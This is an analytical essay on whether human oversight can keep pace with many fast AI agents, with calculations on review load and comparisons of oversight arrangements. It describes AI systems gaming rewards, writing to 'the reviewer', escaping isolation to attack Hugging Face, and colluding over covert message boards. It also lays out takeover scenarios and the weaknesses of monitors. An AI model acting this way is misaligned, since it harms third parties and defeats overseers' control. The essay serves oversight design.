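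Software releases have risen only slightly despite far more code, as they would predict. But slow adoption by careful institutions such as hospitals doesn't stop a careless company from moving quickly. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours on a social network with hundreds of millions of users. The company took it down briefly, and people went on using it afterwards. AI companies also use their own models long before anyone else does, so an accident could happen inside one of them without wider adoption.

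Slow adoption is therefore a good answer to the third danger, at least for a while, because it gives institutions the time they need. It is a weaker answer to the other two, because rogue copies or a would-be dictator don't have to wait for hospitals to update their procedures.

### Many separate services

Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that the usual picture of AI as a single agent with its own long-term plans is misleading. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task for a customer and then stopping. One might translate documents and another design circuits. None would need a goal beyond its task, so none would have a reason to take over.

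If Drexler is right, the first danger shrinks a great deal, but the others remain. In his account, automated research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't rely on AGI agents. The world could change just as fast without such agents, and someone who controlled enough AI services could combine them for a bad purpose.

Companies have also been building agents that Drexler thought unnecessary. Customers want to hand over a whole project instead of managing many separate services, and a system that carries out a project has to plan, remember and recover from setbacks. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that market dynamics could lead separate services to act as one agent without anyone designing them to. Still, developers can keep some of the safety benefit of separate services by giving each copy a narrow task and limited access. In *AGIs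 as collectives*, Ngo suggests that a group of AIs might be safer than a single powerful one because people could deploy its members in more constrained ways.

### Switching off the data centres

AIs run on computers that people own and can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he doesn't think it helps enough to be reassuring. In his scenario, the AIs would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them. They might also exploit security holes in their own company's systems, so that its managers would see copies making money when they were really working on something else. Once they had a base, they could earn money, buy equipment and recruit more allies until people could no longer attack them without unacceptable losses.

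How plausible a secret base is depends on how many copies need to hide. At the roughly 15 digital workers per chip implied by Epoch's central estimate, 10,000 workers would need about 670 H100-class chips and around one megawatt. A front company could rent that without attracting much attention. At the bottom of Epoch's range, they would need about 12,000 chips and 19 megawatts, which is harder to explain. Even at the central estimate, ten million workers would need a data centre on the scale of New Carlisle, which nobody can hide. A secret base is therefore believable for 10,000 workers but not for ten million, and Karnofsky's AIs would have to grow from one to the other without anyone noticing in time.

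Shulman thinks there would be warning signs, but he compares the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also argues that running only a few copies of an AI would not remove the danger, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could multiply on the world's unused computing power, which he describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

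Widespread use of AI also makes it harder to switch off, even if the switch works perfectly, because a shutdown would disrupt the services that rely on it. If payments, deliveries and hospital records all depend on the same data centres, a government will hesitate to cut the power on the basis of an ambiguous warning.

### Defenders with copies of their own

Governments and companies could use fast copies of AI systems to defend against attackers who also have them. The copies could find security holes, watch for intrusions and develop vaccines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that somebody builds carelessly or uses maliciously. OpenAI says its system found nearly one thousand flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them, which supports Amodei's view.

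However, equal numbers of copies don't guarantee an equal contest between attackers and defenders. A defender has to patch every important hole because an attacker needs only one. Drafting a patch may take minutes, but someone still has to test it and install it on machines all over the world, including old ones that nobody maintains. Deployment would take even longer in biology. A lab could design a vaccine in a day, but people would still wait months for factories to make the doses.

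Karnofsky's more fundamental reply is that a balance of power works if each side's AIs stay loyal to that side, but not if the AIs cooperate against people. The defenders' copies would then be part of the attack. Whether the balance holds against AIs acting on their own therefore depends on whether copies with different owners and instructions would cooperate with one another.

### Whether copies cooperate

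Two copies of a model with the same weights don't automatically have the same goals. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy to negotiate the price of a house, the copies have opposite instructions, and neither owner would want them to cooperate. But the copies do share the tendencies that come from training. If one of these is to help other copies at people's expense, every copy may have it.

In a 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested cooperation in groups whose members all ran the same model. The members played a game in which each could give some of its resources to another. The recipient got twice what the giver lost, so the group did best if everyone gave, but each player could do better by keeping its resources. Players could see some of what their partner had done before. After each generation, the most successful half survived, and new players drew on the survivors'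 strategies.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and ended up much richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. When players could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups benefited. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so sharing weights was not enough to produce cooperation.

Elif Akata and colleagues had earlier found that in repeated games, GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after a single betrayal. It was also bad at taking turns with a partner when each did better under a different outcome, although it improved when asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

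These models are now two or more years old, and the games involved sharing resources with other players, not working together against people. The results still show that cooperation can't be taken for granted. Even copies with a common goal can get in each other's way, as Sumner's did when they kept undoing one another's changes. Ngo points out that how well AIs cooperate depends partly on developers, who can train them to cooperate in larger groups or discourage them from communicating in depth. Businesses want agents that work well in teams, so commercial pressure is towards more cooperation.

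The July incident supports the same conclusion. Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. That is much closer to the behaviour that worries Karnofsky than anything in a laboratory game. But it happened once, to one company's agents, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much was due to shared weights and how much to their training or the task. A useful experiment would give copies of one model conflicting instructions from different owners, offer them a chance to collude, and compare them with a group of different models.

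### Amodei's case for slowing down

If people can't respond to AI in time, they can try to respond faster or to slow its development. Amodei's September essay proposes slowing development. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models behave badly in ways that researchers can examine, so he argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer.

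He suggests three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

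The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the co-founder insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. That makes the third step the hardest, since each side has to believe the other is slowing down too. In November he added an outline for legislation that included speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

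Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that every company follows could preserve its lead. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong about the danger. Outside evaluators would help with both problems, as long as the companies can't choose lenient ones or fire them for reporting bad news.

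Pacing, as Amodei describes it, applies to how fast models become more capable. A company could comply fully and still run ten times as many copies of last year's model, or run them on faster chips. If large numbers of those copies could already do serious harm, slower progress on the next model won't give the people monitoring them any more time.

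## Calculating whether human overseers can keep up

The worry that people will respond too late is much older than today's AI. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that a fast machine can finish its task long before they do, so their criticism may come too late to matter. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before the driver has seen it and tried to stop.

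An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which patients may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. Likewise, people who can't follow a machine's work may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

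Wiener also used a real example, IBM's program for playing checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training it could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, and Wiener took this as proof that such machines escape their makers' complete control. Samuel replied in *Science* later that year, denying that a machine has a will of its own and insisting that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He also praised Wiener's earlier paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, as level-headed, in contrast with the one from 1960.

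Samuel's reply has some force against the idea of machines that want to rule us, which Wiener did take seriously, but it doesn't answer the argument about delay. The owner of the bottle factory learns too late that he should have stopped production, even though the factory has no will and does exactly what he told it to do.

Wiener gave no figures for this, but two simple calculations can provide them. The first shows how much a system does before anyone can respond, and the second shows how many people it takes to check its work.

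### Reaction delay

*Reaction delay* is the time between a machine's action and an effective human response. Suppose an alert takes two minutes to reach someone, who then needs five minutes to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to stop the system. In those ten minutes, a system working at 50 times human speed does as much work as a person would do in 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a normal working day.

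The speed ratio of 50 is a projection from AI 2027. The table also uses two measured ratios from earlier, 0.38 for everyday online tasks and 8.5 for work from a range of occupations.

| Reaction delay | Work done at 0.38 times human speed | At 8.5 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.4 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 12 hours | 4.6 hours | 102 hours | 600 hours |
| 12 days | 109 hours | 2,448 hours | 14,400 hours |

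These figures are for one copy. A thousand copies at 8.5 times human speed would do about 1,400 hours of human work, or 35 working weeks, in ten minutes if the job can be divided among them.

An overseer who takes ten minutes to respond is too slow to stop a bank transfer, which can become irreversible in seconds. The same delay would hardly matter if the agent were trying to build a weapon, because the agent would have to wait for deliveries and experiments. Such waits limit what an operator gains from a fast machine, but they also give overseers more time.

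### Review load

The *review load* is the number of reviewer-hours needed for each hour of machine operation:

L = n × a × m/60

- n is the number of agents running.
- a is the number of consequential actions each takes per hour, meaning those that somebody ought to check.
- m is the number of minutes a person needs to check one.

Anthropic reported running 30,000 agents at a time on one platform. Suppose, without measurements to go on, that each agent takes 10 consequential actions an hour and that each action takes two minutes to check. The agents would then take 300,000 actions an hour, which would need 10,000 hours of review, so 10,000 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. If the agents ran all week and each reviewer worked 40 hours, the company would need about 42,000 reviewers, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

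The result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Consequential actions per agent per hour | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Doubling either the number of agents or their speed doubles the number of reviewers needed, as long as the share of actions that needs checking stays the same.

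Now suppose that the company has only 100 reviewers on duty. Each can check 30 actions an hour, so together they check 3,000 out of 300,000, or 1%. If ten of the actions are harmful and the reviewers choose at random, the chance that they see at least one is:

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, they would need to check about 26% of all actions, which takes around 2,600 reviewers.

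Random checks are much more likely to catch a widespread fault than a single copy doing something rare. With 300 harmful actions instead of ten, the same 100 reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Using identical copies can make a fault easier to catch, because a flaw in their shared weights may show up in thousands of places at once, and a reviewer needs to find only one.

### Why a backlog keeps growing

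The reviewers could instead try to check everything in order. But if actions arrive faster than people can check them, the backlog after t hours is:

B = (A − C) × t

A is the number of actions arriving per hour, and C is the number the reviewers can check per hour. As long as A is larger than C, the backlog, B, keeps growing. With 100 reviewers, it grows by 297,000 actions an hour. An action taken one hour after the start would reach a reviewer about four days later.

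A small shortage has the same effect more slowly. If the company had 9,900 reviewers instead of 10,000, the backlog would grow by 3,000 an hour. Reviewers would be 1.7 hours behind after a week and 3.7 days behind after a year, and they would fall about another 3.7 days behind each year after that. Working harder for a week wouldn't fix this, because the backlog would start growing again as soon as they slowed down.

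Delays appear even when there are enough reviewers on average, because actions don't arrive evenly. Under the standard assumptions for a single reviewer (random arrivals and checks that vary in length but average two minutes), the average wait is two minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90%, and more than three hours at 99%. A large team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but it also needs some spare capacity to respond quickly.

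The company can avoid the backlog by making every agent wait for permission before each consequential action. With 100 reviewers, the 30,000 agents could then take only 3,000 such actions an hour, or an average of one per agent every ten hours. Few companies would pay for 30,000 agents on those terms, so they are more likely to review fewer actions or review each one faster.

### How well reviewers pay attention

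The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action recognises it. Approval rates give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permissions it requests. Careful users could also have a high approval rate, because if only one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. To find out whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit, a company would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

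In a similar experiment on another task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Looking for a hidden fault in computer code is a different task, but harmful actions by agents are presumably rarer than one in a hundred. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful actions they look at, the 9.6% chance above falls to 6.8%.

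People also rely too much on machines that are usually right, a tendency known as *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers watched instruments in a simple flight simulation. Those without help noticed 97% of the important events, while those with a computer meant to alert them noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag. A safety check that makes its users less watchful can therefore improve safety less than its accuracy suggests.

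### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to reviewers at work comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are added. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

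Over ten months, the company's developers went from 21 pull requests a month each to 44, and by the end the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

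| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

If we apply these shares to the total number of pull requests, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, but the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

The median reviewer also kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while silently approving about twice as many as before. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work got a quick approval or none at all. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, though, and He and colleagues couldn't observe how long people spent on each review.

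Even so, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change, usually because it had broken something, stayed flat or fell slightly. After one of their AI-written changes went in, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against alarm. Much of the earlier human review may have been catching very few problems, or the automated reviewers may have been catching them instead.

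He and his colleagues are cautious about these figures. People may have used AI for the safer changes, and if the share of changes reverted stays constant while the total grows much larger, there are still more reverts. Reverts also miss faults that nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The undiscovered faults matter most for the risks discussed here, because if an agent hid a security hole on purpose, the revert rate would not change until somebody found it.

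The company is a single case, and an unusually favourable one, with no limit on how much its engineers could spend on AI tools. But public code shows something similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. When a pull request showed no sign of AI, someone other than its author reviewed it about 80% of the time. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. "Fleet operators", contributors who appear to run many agents at once, were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use. Their rate was only about 50% then, and it later fell below 30%.

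The gap in review between AI and non-AI work disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. That suggests a few very productive people account for most of the gap, and that the typical developer who uses AI gets about as much review as anyone else. This is only partly reassuring, because the people running the most agents are the ones whose work most needs checking.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote alone.

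### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some of the problems were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

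The dates below come mostly from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained administrator access to an internal service, and take it offline |
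| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |

OpenAI therefore made the connection 12 days after the activity began, nine days after the break-in began and a week after the victim had ended it. By contrast, agents took under 13 hours to go from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

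Most of the agents had stopped before Hugging Face shut the rest out, but apparently not because anyone had noticed the attack. Many went silent together at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, but don't know why.

The agents also had trouble keeping up with one another. They had developed a custom of announcing risky steps on the message board so that others could object. One agent announced such a step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

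OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs on at least three occasions before 8 July, so the speed and number of the machines do not fully explain the incident. On 27 June, staff identified the message board and the test that was producing it, and let the test run. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of agents communicating with one another, and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That was a failure of judgement, and more people with the same understanding might well have made the same decision.

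OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring detects a problem, CyberScoop reports. An alert that quick could have left more than 12 of those 13 hours to stop the agents, if whoever received it understood what it meant.

### How long the record takes to read

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents produced over 70,000 messages and files. They could identify with certainty 63,363 messages and 5,161 files from the period they studied, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The reading times below are assumptions, as is the average of 3 million tokens per transcript.

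| Material | Assumed reading time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 63,363 messages | 30 seconds each | 528 hours |
| The same messages | 2 minutes each | 2,112 hours |
| 5,161 files | 10 minutes each | 860 hours |
| 1,300 transcripts | 238 words a minute | 205,000 hours |

At two minutes each, the messages alone would take one person about a year of full-time work to read. This may be an underestimate, since the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. The transcripts would take about a century.

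Reading the messages as they appeared would have been far more manageable. The agents sent an average of 520 an hour for about five days. At that rate, five people on duty at a time could have kept up if each message took 30 seconds to read, or 18 people if each took two minutes, though they would have fallen behind at the busiest times. OpenAI could easily have afforded that many people, but those in charge would have needed to know that the board was worth reading.

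Hugging Face's records allow a rough check on the earlier assumption of ten consequential actions an hour. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach totals the daily counts in the company's report and gets 17,613 actions, or about 25 for each of the 700 agents. Hundreds of the agents joined the attack around noon on 11 July and many stopped early the next morning, so they may have taken about two actions an hour each. At that rate, 30,000 agents would need 2,000 reviewers on duty instead of 10,000. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

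The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they had to give most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice.

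## Choosing an oversight arrangement for fast and numerous systems

When agents act faster than people can read, their operator has to choose which actions to check, and whether to check them before or after they take effect. There are seven main options, and most operators will need several of them.

| Arrangement | What it catches | Cost in speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any harm a reviewer can recognise, before it happens | Very high | Reviewers start approving out of habit |
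| Approval of irreversible actions only | Mistakes that nobody could undo later | Low if such actions are rare | Someone wrongly classes an action as reversible |
| Random sampling | Faults that occur often | None | Rare faults slip through, and people find the others late |
| AI reviewers with people above them | Whatever the reviewing model can recognise | Low, but it uses hardware | Reviewers and agents share blind spots |
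| Limits on rate or number of copies | Nothing, but they cap the harm done per hour | Depends on the limit | A few actions may be enough to do serious harm |
| Automatic halts | Sudden changes in something measurable | None until a halt, then total | False alarms, and harm that moves no measurement |
| Easy reversal | Nothing, but it shortens the harm | Low | Nobody notices in time, or the harm can't be undone |

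Approval of every action suits decisions that are few and serious. A large fleet would spend nearly all its time waiting.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions avoids most of the waiting, but somebody has to list which actions those are, and an action that is reversible at first can become irreversible. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website within seconds, but the correction doesn't undo purchases customers have already made.

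Operators can also make more actions reversible, although some, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone. If a bank holds its agents' payments for a day, a reviewer has 24 hours to stop one instead of seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. This worked because the company had kept the earlier version and somebody spotted the problem quickly.

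Rate limits give the other arrangements time to work. If a fleet may send at most 100 payments an hour, each of up to $1,000, it can't lose more than $1 million in ten hours. A limit on the number of copies has a similar effect, but it weakens when each copy gets faster, so a limit on actions per hour is safer. These limits apply to models that already exist, unlike proposals to slow AI development.

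### Using AI to oversee AI

*Scalable oversight* uses AI to help weaker overseers, whether people or models, judge stronger systems. Someone who couldn't find the flaw in a 5,000-line program may be able to confirm it once an AI has pointed to the line. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still.

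Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_o − E_g)/400))

E_g is the overseer's rating in that game, and E_o is the opponent's. With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

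General ability helps more in some games and roles than in others, so Engels and colleagues also measured how ratings in each game rose with general ability. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how often oversight with the best number of nested steps would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

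| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one secretly working against them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. The estimated success rates are therefore poor in all four games, and they generally fall as the gap widens.

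Nesting can help because each overseer faces a smaller gap in ability. But every step has to succeed, and three steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best when the opponent has the advantage even at equal general ability.

These percentages are not forecasts for real companies, because the prompts told the models to be deceptive, the games were much simpler than real work, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The differences between the games are more useful. In Debate, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they were debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot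 than those of weaker models. An operator should therefore prefer checks that get more reliable as the overseer improves, and test whether they do.

The risk also depends on how often a company relies on such a check. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 69 rounds. That takes nearly six years at one round a month, but only about ten weeks at one round a day.

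### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

One remedy for an unreliable AI reviewer is to run several. If ten reviewers each missed 20% of harmful actions, and their mistakes were independent, all ten would miss only about one harmful action in ten million (0.2^10).

Now suppose that all the reviewers share a blind spot covering some of the harmful actions, and that their other mistakes are independent. The table gives the chance that all of them miss a given harmful action.

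| Reviewers | No shared blind spot | Blind spot covers 10% of harmful actions | Covers 15% | Covers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20% |

If the reviewers' shared blind spot covers 15% of harmful actions, adding a second reviewer helps, but the next eight add almost nothing. If the blind spot accounts for every mistake the reviewers make, ten reviewers catch no more than one does. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to do little better than a single copy.

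Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was also high between some models with no publicly known connection, such as one from Google and one from the company Writer, which agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a better reviewer may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with the model it reviews.

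Voting doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

An operator could instead send an action to a person whenever any reviewer objects. People would then see harmful actions that only one reviewer notices, but they would also get every reviewer's false alarms. If ten reviewers each independently flag 2% of harmless actions, people would have to check about 18% of those actions.

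A shared blind spot also makes a mistaken report more persuasive. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), when two sources are wrong equally often, a model is misled more by the one whose mistakes resemble its own. An AI reviewer is therefore especially likely to accept an agent's error that the reviewer would have made itself.

These percentages come from exam questions and may not carry over to an agent's actions, but they are still a good reason to combine different kinds of checks. A fixed rule that blocks payments above $10,000 is crude, but it still applies when a model misreads an invoice.

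### Automatic halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have much longer experience than AI companies with programs that act faster than people. On 6 May 2010, a fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators later found that the program set its selling rate by recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Within minutes the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

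The futures exchange's automatic system then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Some trades in individual companies' shares had gone through at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, so the market relied on cancelling trades as well as pausing trading.

Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since the 1987 crash, but the fall stopped just short of their 10% threshold. Regulators responded in June 2010 with a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this with price bands that block trades too far from the recent average. They also changed the market-wide breakers, which now stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20%. The 7% breaker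 stopped trading four times in March 2020.

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a different kind of failure on 1 August 2012. It had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. An obsolete function on the eighth turned 212 customer orders into millions, and within 45 minutes the firm had made over four million trades and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made things worse.

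Automatically blocking new orders once Knight's total position reached a limit would have contained the loss without anyone having to understand the fault. The firm also could not rely on having its trades reversed, because exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks.

A badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5% and closing the market for the day when they fell 7%. The thresholds were so close that many investors apparently hurried to sell before the market closed. Trading ended early on two days in the first week, once after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the system.

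Halts should work for agents when trouble quickly shows up in a number, such as money spent, files deleted or failed logins. They are much less useful against a security hole that an agent has written into a program, because no number changes until somebody exploits it. Agents can also be harder to stop safely than trading on an exchange. Trading in a share can be paused for five minutes, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the operator needs to plan safe stopping points.

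### A mixed arrangement for 1,000 agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each takes 10 consequential actions an hour. If a person takes two minutes to review each action, the company would need about 333 reviewers on duty to check all 10,000 actions every hour.

The company could instead require a person's approval for the irreversible actions, which we assume are 1% of the total. An AI reviewer checks the rest and holds anything suspicious until a person has looked at it. If it flags 2% of the actions it checks, nearly all of the flags will be false alarms. People also check a random 1% of the actions it doesn't flag.

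| Human check | Actions per hour | Minutes each | Reviewers kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | 100 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Actions the AI reviewer flags | 198 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Random sample of the rest | 97 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 395 | | 18.2 |

With 24 reviewers on duty, each would be working about three quarters of the time, which leaves some capacity for busy periods. Keeping 24 on duty all week would take a staff of about 100. If each held action waits ten minutes, the agents lose about 5% of their time. If the same 24 people had to approve every action, the fleet would be limited to 7% of its normal pace.

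To estimate how many harmful actions get past review, consider 100 hours, in which the fleet takes a million actions. Suppose that 100 of these are harmful and that 10 of those 100 are irreversible. Suppose also that the AI reviewer misses 20% of the harmful actions it checks, and that people miss 30%, as they did in the earlier experiment with rare targets.

| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
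| Harmful actions | 10 | 90 |
| Stopped | 7 | 50 |
| Missed by the AI reviewer | Not checked | 18 |
| Wrongly released by a person | 3 | 22 |

People release more harmful reversible actions than the AI reviewer misses. Anthropic had this problem when it screened its training tasks. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Requiring a second person to agree before a flagged action is released would cut those releases from 22 to about 6 if the two people's mistakes were independent, and would require about seven more reviewers.

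The company could also have the AI reviewer check the irreversible actions and let either the AI or the person block them. On average, 0.6 of the 10 would then get through if the AI's and the person's mistakes were independent. If the person missed everything the AI missed, 2 would get through.

The random sample is meant to catch widespread faults, and will almost never contain one of the 18 actions that the AI reviewer missed. Suppose a bad update makes 1% of the fleet's actions harmful in a way the AI reviewer can't detect. People checking the sample would have a 95% chance of noticing within about four and a half hours. By then the agents would have taken about 440 harmful actions, most of which the company can probably undo if it keeps a week of backups.

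Automatic halts deal with problems that develop too quickly for a person to stop in time. If a person takes half an hour to respond, the fleet takes 5,000 more actions, but if a rule stops the fleet within a second, it takes only about three. For example, the company might stop all the agents if deletions reached five times their usual rate.

Finally, a limit keeps the approval queue manageable. If irreversible requests doubled to 200 an hour, the 24 reviewers would fall further and further behind. With a cap of 150 an hour, they could keep up, though with little time to spare.

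The number of reviewers depends mostly on the share of irreversible actions. If that share were 10% instead of 1%, approvals alone would take 83 reviewers. Before hiring them, the company should find out how many of those actions it could make reversible.

### How copying helps overseers

Copying also makes some kinds of oversight possible that would never work with people. Before release, a company can put a model through the same dilemma 30,000 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, which it couldn't do with a job applicant. The copies it later deploys will have exactly the weights it tested.

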